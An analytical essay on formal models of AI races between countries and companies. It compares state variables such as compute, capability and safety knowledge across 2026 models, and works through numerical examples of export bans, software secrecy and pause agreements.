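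If the finish is close, the prize matters far more than earnings along the way. When all teams are careless, prizes arrive s times as fast but survive only with probability 1 − p, so teams do better if all are careful when p is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so care spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, teams would all be better off careful but end up careless. If the finish is far away, earnings along the way matter more, and in some conditions teams are more cautious than is best for society. A regulator who used this model would therefore need to know roughly how far away the finish is.

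### Is there a decisive threshold?

The main argument for a threshold is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose the growth rate of a country's capability x is itself proportional to x:

dx/dt = rx²

The solution is x = 1/(r(T − t)), which becomes infinite at time T. If a follower always trails by seven months, the average lag for Chinese models, the leader's small advantage in capability becomes large as T approaches. Two years before T, the leader's capability is 1.3 times the follower's. Seven months before T, it is twice the follower's, and one month before T, it is eight times.

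No real capability becomes infinite, and a chip shortage or slow experiments could stop the acceleration early. The conclusion also depends on how strong the feedback is. If dx/dt = rx, capability grows exponentially, and a fixed lag gives the leader a constant proportional advantage.

A threshold could also come from what the leader does with its lead, such as disabling the rival's data centres or gaining a military advantage that the rival cannot undo in time. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) treat decisiveness as a variable instead of assuming that any lead is enough. In a more decisive race, a small lead in performance makes a bigger difference to the chance of winning. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

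Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise give the winner's advantage a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. The smaller this advantage, the less fear of catastrophe it takes for two states to both prefer a pause. The size of the advantage may therefore matter more for policy than who is ahead.

The record of recent models is so far evidence against a decisive threshold. GPT-4 led for almost a year, and other companies still caught up. A leader who crossed such a threshold today would have to make its advantage permanent within months, before a follower crossed it too. This evidence is limited, because followers catching up quickly below a threshold does not prove that they could do so above it.

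Nobody knows where a threshold would lie, and this affects the choice of state variable. Suppose each new step at the frontier has a 5 per cent chance of being the decisive one. The expected distance to the finish is then always 20 steps, however many the leader has already taken. Only the gap between the two countries matters, because a follower can win only by overtaking. Stafford and Trager's draft makes a similar assumption.

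Finally, crossing a threshold may not end the race. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and then it and the Soviet Union competed over hydrogen bombs and missiles. AI models cross sharp thresholds on particular tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Zero Energy network, but defenders can build a harder network, which creates a new threshold.

A finish line is a reasonable assumption when a model covers one well-defined ability over a period too short for the rival to respond. Whether the whole competition between the United States and China has a finish line is disputed, so a model of that competition that includes one assumes an answer to the question.

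### The same race without a finish line

Changing the prize in the worked example, while keeping the costs the same, shows how much the finish line matters. Each side now receives 0.25 per period, for ever, for every step it is ahead, and loses 0.25 per period for every step it is behind. If both sides discount the future at 10 per cent per period, one extra step is worth 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. The first step in a period costs 1 and the second costs another 2, so both are worth taking.

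Without a finish line, both sides sprint in every period, whatever the gap. A follower ten steps behind gains as much from its next step as it would if they were level, so it never gives up, and the leader never slows down. Together they spend 6 per period forever, and the gap does not change. With a finish line, a lead of two steps cut their combined spending to 1.

The gap affects effort again if the value of a step depends on who is ahead. Suppose a step is worth 2.5 to the follower but 1.5 to the leader, perhaps because a country fears inferiority more than it enjoys superiority. The follower then sprints while the leader walks, and the gap closes. If the values are reversed, the leader sprints, the follower walks, and the gap keeps growing.

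Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, models firms that compete for one patent after another. One firm tends to become more and more dominant when competition to sell the products is intense, but the lead can change hands repeatedly when it is milder. In another of his models, a tug-of-war, a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead, however many stages either has completed. The gap between the firms is the only state variable, and both make much less effort once one of them has a lead.

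A race without an end also lets a leader stop and wait, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), where capability can get ahead of safety and expose both sides to disaster.

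## Three models from 2026 and the variables they chose

If two countries stop training better models but keep buying chips, their capability stands still while their computing power grows. Whether that counts as a pause depends on the state variable. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) tracks computing capacity. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tracks the capabilities of two rivals, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tracks compute, capability and safety knowledge separately.

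### Computing capacity as national power

Clancy and Naugle assume that a country's total computing capacity determines its national power in AI. They measure this capacity in zettaFLOPS (10^21 operations per second). They call a number of operations (FLOP) a stock and operations per second (FLOPS) a flow. In a race model, however, total FLOPS behaves like a stock because chips installed last year still work this year.

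The 11 large data centres listed in the paper total about 12 zettaFLOPS, of which the only Chinese site provides 0.67. The paper's figure for the speed of an H100 is twice Epoch AI's, so its totals are not comparable with those based on Epoch AI's figure, but the ratio between countries is unaffected.

Their model is a diagram of which quantities raise or lower which others, with no equations or simulation yet. One loop describes growth and underinvestment. As AI use grows, demand for chips, electricity, cooling water and skilled workers exceeds what the country can supply. The shortage prompts investment, which adds capacity after a delay and allows further growth. If the investment comes too late, growth stops. Each input has its own delay, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for electricity.

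Suppose a country has chips and electricity for 100 units of computing. Chips for another 50 units arrive in year 1, but the government notices only then that it lacks the electricity to run them, and new power stations take three years. Usable capacity stays at 100 until year 4 and then jumps to 150. The delay also wastes money. If chips offer 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, the money spent on those 50 units would have bought about 110 units in year 4.

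A second loop connects the two countries. When a rival's AI power grows relative to a country's own, the country's government sees a threat and directs more electricity, water, workers and infrastructure to AI. This is the reaction term in Richardson's equations. Governments in this model can also reduce the rival's capacity by cutting off supplies, hacking or using force, and Richardson's equations have no term for that. Clancy and Naugle point to Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. The American rule on rented chips is a peaceful example.

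Clancy and Naugle expect growth to be S-shaped, fast at first and then leveling off, because inputs run short. They plan to test this hypothesis by simulation. It depends on their decision to leave out improvements in training methods, so the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3, for example, would not have changed China's score.

They partly make up for this by also counting each country's frontier models by generation, much as analysts count fighter aircraft. They make separate counts for the newest generation, the last three and all generations. They assume it takes five models to create a new generation, a number they admit is arbitrary. The comparison with aircraft is also weak for older models because, unlike old fighters, they add little to the newest one.

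Their measure of sovereignty, the share of a country's computing capacity that the country itself controls, is more useful. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about 36 per cent of its computing power abroad, which would give it a score of 0.64. A figure for total capacity would not show how much of it the new American rule could remove.

### Capability that never decays

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each of two companies chooses a development speed a between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability A changes at the rate

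dA/dt = a

so its capability today is its starting level plus the integral of all its past speeds. The equation has no depreciation term, and a company that pauses keeps everything it has achieved.

The state of the race at any moment consists of the two companies' capabilities and a safety threshold X. The threshold is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate g < 1. If the more capable company is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

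Until a disaster happens, company i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_j is its rival's capability and α is greater than β. Developing faster has no direct cost. If the rival gains one unit of capability while company i stands still, i's profit falls by a factor of e^β. With β = 1, that is a loss of 63 per cent, although i's model works exactly as before. Obsolescence therefore enters through the payoff and not through the stock. This matches what happened to GPT-4.

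The difference matters if both companies pause together. If capability itself depreciated, both would get worse unless they kept training. In this model, neither loses anything if both stop. Unlike Richardson's equations, the formula also gives the same results regardless of the capability index's zero point. Adding the same number to both capabilities and the threshold multiplies all profits by a constant, so it changes no one's decision.

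Two companies that are level and exactly at the safety threshold can race, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits and h the chance of disaster per unit of time above the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and each unit of current profit has a present value of

1 / (r − g(α − β))

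If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the risk of disaster acts as extra discounting:

1 / (r + h − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more to both if h is above (1 − g)(α − β). A leader whose rival will race regardless faces a different choice. Slowing down costs it α(1 − g) in profit growth, and it suffers from the rival's progress either way, so slowing down alone pays only if h is above (1 − g)α. These two limits divide the results into three regions:

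| Risk of disaster, h | What can last in equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

If the risk rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable. In the middle region, both companies would earn more by pacing, but each races if it expects the other to. In one example from this region, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down until its racing rival catches up. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, because a company then gives up less growth by waiting for safety.

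Secrecy makes pacing harder, and a long enough gap between a company's internal and public models can make it impossible. Suppose a company's capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a model, after a delay L. The company can then race secretly and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. With the values in the table, r = 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, the paper's formula allows pacing only if the delay is shorter than 0.61 units of time. At a risk of 0.7, the limit is 0.20.

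The results also depend on whether danger comes from having a capability or from increasing it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a pause leaves the danger in place until safety catches up. If the frontier is one unit above the threshold and g = 0.5, catching up takes two units of time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that stopping removes all future risk and that both companies keep earning from the technology they have. Poor visibility favours racing in this model too. If companies learn too slowly that a rival has decided to stop, neither may ever stop.

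### A gap that stays the same while time runs out

Gan models the period between two levels of AI. At F = 0, AI automates machine-learning engineering, and at F = 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability F grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is compute and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. The function φ (phi) gives the productivity of research, which rises tenfold between the two levels because better models help with research. The exponent ε is one half, so four times as much compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months.

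The follower's capability F_B grows through its own research and through diffusion from the leader:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + λ(F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts from a level a and grows at a rate γ as compute accumulates. The second is the leakage term used earlier for know-how, which closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and falls to zero if the follower overtakes the leader.

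A third variable, safety knowledge, grows through safety research and reduces the risk of catastrophe at every later level of capability. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the risk to 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. In the baseline, half the risk comes from having dangerous AI systems and half from training stronger ones, so the model combines the two assumptions that Fudenberg and Koh made separately.

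In the calibrated model, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, which fades as the gap closes. Near the end, the follower has to rely on its own slow research.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause capability research. The gap between them stays the same, and so does diffusion if one of them cheats, because diffusion depends on the gap. But compute keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later does its own research faster. The table gives the results, with the last column showing what each country would have to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating:

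| Months into the pause | Follower's own research speed if it cheats | Months it needs to catch up | Cost of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The costs come from a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but only 1.0 if the rival finds out before the cheater has caught up. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 per cent. With less time to respond, inspectors have to look harder to keep that chance the same.

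Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. That covers the monitoring needed only if the follower would take at least 6.89 months to catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, so voluntary cooperation is possible only until then. The capability gap stays the same from the first day to month 18.9, so an observer who tracked only the gap would miss the fall in catch-up time.

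*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a similar danger without a formal model. It calls compute that piles up during an agreement "dry tinder", because that compute could make AI progress very fast if the agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a race after such a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous than one without any agreement. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, includes a five-year pause. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a defence of the proposal, still favours growing compute under an agreement, provided that governments prepare to control it if the agreement fails.

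Separate variables also make it possible to compare policies. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, while halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months. A model that tracked only chips could represent the first policy but not the second. If the follower also matched the leader's safety research during the pause, cooperation would become more valuable to both and would be supportable until month 25.5, even though the follower's catch-up time would not change.

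### Which numbers are assumptions

The 12 months are an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project. It judged that the American lead is about four to eight months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan took six and 12 months from these estimates and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. The 81 per cent is therefore inferred from two judgements, not from a measurement of distillation or any other leak.

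It is also sensitive to those judgements. If both countries' speeds are constant, the follower catches a halted leader in

ln(1 + u)/λ

months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a lag of four months implies a diffusion share of 94 per cent, and a lag of eight months implies 58 per cent.

Gan also varied how the follower keeps up while leaving it six months behind:

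| Follower's progress from diffusion | Its own research speed relative to the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 | Never starts |
| None | 100% | 4.4 | Never starts |

The first row is the baseline, in which the follower's own research runs at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. China has much more compute than that, a seventh of the American total, which would give it 38 per cent of the American research speed if ε is one half and both countries use their chips equally well. That falls between the second and third rows, where cooperation lasts only a few months. Either China would catch up in less than the estimated year, or Chinese developers get much less progress out of their chips than American ones do.

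Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. The companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), uses the same doubling time, but as a calibration choice, so it is not independent evidence. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, well above Epoch AI's latest figure of 2.6-fold for the world's arithmetic capacity. At Epoch AI's rate, research capacity would grow only about two thirds as fast, and the response time would shrink more slowly.

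No data support the values that the two countries place on winning and surviving, or the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would make cooperation supportable until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent cooperation from ever starting. The game also uses much milder risks than the rest of the model, whose simulations give a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. With those risks in the game, Gan finds that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then supportable until month 10.4.

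The result also depends on what counts as winning. In the game, a country loses its position once its rival overtakes the paused frontier. But if the follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waited until the end, the leader would still reach F = 1 first, in month 39.6. If only reaching F = 1 mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

Fudenberg and Koh don't calibrate their model to any real industry. If one unit of time were a year, r = 3 would mean that companies value a profit a year away at only 5 per cent of the same profit today. The three regions follow from the algebra, but nobody knows which one describes the AI industry.

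### What happens if the models exchange variables

If computing capacity were the only variable, both countries' national power would still grow 16-fold in two years during Gan's pause, while the ratio between them stayed the same. A government that compared ratios would see no change in the threat, and one that compared absolute amounts would see the gap grow 16-fold. Neither government could tell from its comparison how long its rival would need to catch up.

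Leaving out diffusion would also make the follower look less dangerous. Its own research would be just as slow, and it would need about 20 months, instead of 12, to catch a halted leader. Cooperation would seem supportable until about month 26, seven months later than in Gan's result, and inspectors would do too little in the meantime.

With Fudenberg and Koh's capability variable, the date would not matter. Their maximum speed is always 1, so a country half a unit behind needs half a unit of time to catch up, whether it starts cheating on the first day or ten years later. If monitoring was worthwhile at the start, it would remain so.

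Adding compute to their model also makes its possible outcomes change over time. Suppose stockpiled chips permanently raise the maximum speed from 1 to v. The two limits on risk become (v − g)(α − β) and (v − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a constant risk of 0.9, both racing and pacing are possible at v = 1. Once v exceeds 1.4, the lower limit is above 0.9 and only racing is possible. At Gan's rate of compute growth, v reaches 1.4 in about six months.

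The choice of variable also changes the modelled effect of an attack. Suppose missiles destroy a tenth of a country's chips, but copies of its best AI model survive elsewhere. In Clancy and Naugle's terms, the country has lost a tenth of its national power. Its capability is unchanged in both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, but in Gan's its own research becomes about 5 per cent slower.

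## A worked example: one race measured in four variables

Suppose two countries, A and B, buy AI chips for four years. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China. A spends 100 units of money in year 0 and doubles its spending every year, while B always spends a fifth as much. One unit of money buys one unit of chips. A starts with 100 units of chips and B with 20. Each year, both lose a quarter of their chips and add the new purchases, so A has 0.75 × 100 + 200 = 275 units in year 1.

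Software efficiency triples every year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, and the improvements reach both countries immediately. If both countries always use the same share of their chips for training, effective compute is the chip stock multiplied by 1, 3, 9 and 27 in successive years. The capability index is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so a tenfold increase adds one point.

| Year | Spending, A / B | Chips, A / B | Effective compute, A / B | Index, A / B |
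|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 | 2.00 / 1.30 |
| 1 | 200 / 40 | 275 / 55 | 825 / 165 | 2.92 / 2.22 |
| 2 | 400 / 80 | 606 / 121 | 5,456 / 1,091 | 3.74 / 3.04 |
| 3 | 800 / 160 | 1,255 / 251 | 33,877 / 6,775 | 4.53 / 3.83 |

### Difference, ratio and lag

| Measure of A's lead | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in spending | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
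| Difference in chips | 80 | 220 | 485 | 1,004 |
| Difference in effective compute | 80 | 660 | 4,365 | 27,101 |
| Ratio in spending, chips or effective compute | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference in index | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lag in chips (years) | – | – | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Lag in effective compute (years) | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The absolute gap grows 8-fold in spending, about 12.5-fold in chips and 339-fold in effective compute. The ratio stays at 5 to 1, so the gap on the index stays at log 5, or 0.70. The first lag entries are blank because A's history in the example doesn't go back far enough.

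As with know-how, the lag is the gap in natural logarithms divided by the growth rate. Once the stock of chips doubles every year, the lag in chips is ln 5 / ln 2 = 2.3 years. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year, twofold from chips and threefold from software, so its lag is ln 5 / ln 6 = 0.9 years. In the table, the lag in chips is still below 2.3 years because A's stock grew faster at first (2.75-fold in year 1 and 2.07-fold in year 3), and it lengthens only because that growth is slowing. A government watching this lag might think B was losing ground, although B's stock has stayed at exactly a fifth of A's.

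When an indicator grows slowly, even a small gap can mean a long lag. *S-Time-Distance* (2018) reports that life expectancy in the EU differs by less than 7 per cent between women and men, but that men are 26 years behind. In the example, effective compute grows quickly, so B is only 11 months behind A even though A has five times as much.

The 11-month lag depends heavily on how fast software improves. It would be two years at the lowest estimate that Epoch AI reviewed, about 1.1-fold a year, and three months at the highest, about 300-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is faster than chips grow in the example. At that rate, a 5 to 1 ratio in chips is a lag of 1.3 years.

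B lags A by 2.3 years, but it will never draw level if both countries keep growing at the same rate. *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987) calculates the time needed to catch up by dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the difference between the two growth rates. If B's chips grew 2.5-fold a year while A's doubled, B would need ln 5 / (ln 2.5 − ln 2) = 7.2 years.

### Escalation or stalemate

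Suppose B's government reacts to A's lead by buying 10 extra units of chips in year 0, and later changes this amount in proportion to the lead. Suppose also that these purchases don't affect the race itself. By year 3, the government would be buying 80 extra units if it watched the difference in spending and 125 if it watched the difference in chips, which looks like escalation. If it watched the ratio or the index, it would still be buying 10, which looks like stalemate.

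If it reacted to the difference in effective compute, it would buy 3,388 extra units, more than four times A's whole budget. No government could sustain that, so a linear reaction to effective compute is implausible even if effective compute is the best measure of what a country can train.

Governments have often thought of military strength as a ratio to a rival's. Huntington (1958) notes in *Arms Races* that France kept its navy at about two thirds of British strength from the middle of the 18th century to the 1840s, and that both countries returned to this ratio after a naval race. An unequal ratio can therefore be stable if both sides accept it. Intriligator also analysed a model in which each side aims for a fixed ratio. If A wants five times B's chips and B wants a fifth of A's, both can be satisfied. But if B wants a quarter, the race never ends, because each time B reaches its quarter,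 A has to expand by 25 per cent to restore its own ratio.

Huntington contrasts such goals with absolute ones, such as the American aim in 1956 to have enough airpower to devastate the Soviet Union, whatever the size of the Soviet air force. If B only wanted 5,000 units of effective compute, it would have them by year 3 and could stop. Huntington points out that there would be no arms races if every state had absolute goals.

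The choice between ratio and difference also affects whether the weaker side gives up. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two formulas for A's chance of winning a contest. In the simplest version of the first, only the ratio matters:

C_A / (C_A + C_B)

In the second, only the difference matters:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(C_A − C_B)))

Here C_A and C_B are what each side commits, and k sets how much each unit of difference counts. If C is the chip stock, B's chance under the first formula is 17 per cent every year. Under the second, with k = 0.01, B's chance falls from 31 per cent in year 0 to 10 per cent, then 0.8 per cent, then less than 0.01 per cent. With the same chip stocks, the first formula therefore gives a lasting contest and the second gives a victory for A.

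Under the ratio formula, B always commits something. If B committed nothing, A could win with almost no effort and would cut back, which would give B a reason to compete again. Under the difference formula, one side can commit nothing and have no reason to return. In Hirshleifer's example, with k = 0.04, a side that values the prize at 400 commits about 66 units. Its rival, which values the prize at 100, commits none and still has a 7 per cent chance of winning.

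Hirshleifer associates the ratio formula with full information and an open battlefield, and the difference formula with imperfect information and places where the loser can retreat. The second description seems closer to AI, but nobody has tested either formula on AI. If C in the difference formula is the capability index, the formula becomes a ratio formula in effective compute, because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio.

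### A year without new chips

Now suppose B cannot buy any chips in year 4, perhaps because of an export ban, while A spends 1,600 as planned.

| | Year 3 | Year 4 without the ban | Year 4 with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's spending | 160 | 320 | 0 |
| B's chips | 251 | 508 | 188 |
| B's effective compute | 6,775 | 41,164 | 15,244 |
| B's index | 3.83 | 4.61 | 4.18 |
| A's lead in chips | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 13.5 to 1 |
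| A's lead on the index | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.13 |
| Lag in chips (years) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Lag in effective compute (years) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

B's spending falls to zero and its number of chips falls by 25 per cent, but its effective compute still rises to 2.25 times its previous level because the remaining chips run software that is three times as efficient.

A's government could draw different conclusions depending on which variable it watched. If it watched B's spending, it would think it had won. Hirshleifer's ratio formula gives the same result for spending, since a side that commits nothing is certain to lose, but applied to chips it still gives B a 7 per cent chance of winning. If A's government wanted only a 5 to 1 lead in chips, it could cancel its own purchases for the year, because its surviving 941 units would be five times B's 188.

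A government that tracked B's effective compute would see it more than double under a complete ban. The government might suspect smuggling and tighten the controls, or buy more chips itself, even though the ban was working. On the index, B still progresses but more slowly, gaining 0.35 points compared with 0.79 the year before.

B's government would have more reason for alarm than in any earlier year, whether it watched the ratio, the index or the lag. Huntington thought that rapid shifts in the balance of power make one side or the other more willing to start a war. The danger may therefore be greatest when a reading looks like victory to A.

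The ban matters less if the concern is a particular dangerous ability. Suppose this ability requires 10,000 units of effective compute, and that effective compute grows smoothly within each year. A reaches that level a third of the way through year 2. B reaches it about 0.9 years later without the ban and 1.15 years later with it, so the ban delays B by only about three months. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use the term "access effect" for the way efficiency improvements reduce the investment needed for a given level of performance, so that more countries or companies can reach it. The same improvements also take the largest investor further ahead in absolute terms. They suggest that leaders use the time before others catch up to build defences, and a three-month delay adds little to that time.

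The effect of a one-year ban also fades quickly. If B returns to spending a fifth as much as A in year 5, A's lead in chips drops to 6.5 to 1, and by year 7 it is 5.2 to 1. If B can also spend the 320 units it saved during the ban, A's lead in year 5 is only 4.6 to 1. This is smaller than before the ban because the chips B bought a year late have had a year less to wear out. This assumes that sellers can supply the extra chips without raising the price.

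For the same reason, the usual lag overstates how far the ban sets B back. In year 4, B's chip stock is where A's was 3.4 years earlier. But if B resumes buying without spending the money it saved, it reaches A's year 4 stock only 2.4 years later. Sicherl distinguishes between these two lags, the first measured from the past and the second projected into the future.

If half of all chips wore out each year, A's lead in year 4 would be 20 to 1 instead of 13.5 to 1. B's effective compute would still rise by half that year, and would fall only if B lost more than two thirds of its chips.

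A ban might also make B's chips last longer, because B would have no newer ones to replace them with. If B lost only 9 per cent that year, A's lead would be 11 to 1.

### If software stops reaching B

So far, both countries have had the same software. Now suppose there is no ban on chips, but A keeps every software improvement after year 0 to itself and B makes none of its own. The table also includes a milder case, in which each improvement reaches B a year late.

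| When new software reaches B | A's lead in effective compute, year 1 | A's lead, year 3 | Lag, year 3 (years) | When B reaches 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 0.9 | Year 3.2 |
| A year late | 15 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 1.5 | Year 3.8 |
| Never | 15 to 1 | 135 to 1 | 2.6 | Year 8.3 |

If the software never reaches B, A's lead grows 27-fold in three years, and the gap on the index widens from 0.70 to 2.13. Spending and chips are the same as in the original example, so a government that watched either ratio would still see a stalemate. B would reach the dangerous level of effective compute five years later than in the original example, whereas the one-year chip ban would delay it by three months.

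Adding the chip ban in year 4 raises A's lead to 1,094 to 1. B's effective compute then falls by 25 per cent, as its chips do, so a government that tracked B's effective compute would no longer mistake the ban for a failure.

Know-how leaks, so the middle row of the table, in which a constant delay produces a constant lead, is more realistic than complete secrecy. B would also do its own research. If B's software efficiency doubled each year while A's tripled, A's lead would be 17 to 1 in year 3.

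Even without secrecy, A's lead could grow if better methods help large training runs more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found. If the same methods improved B's efficiency 2.5-fold a year and A's threefold, A's effective compute would grow from 5 times B's to 8.6 times B's by year 3, with no change in the ratio of chips.
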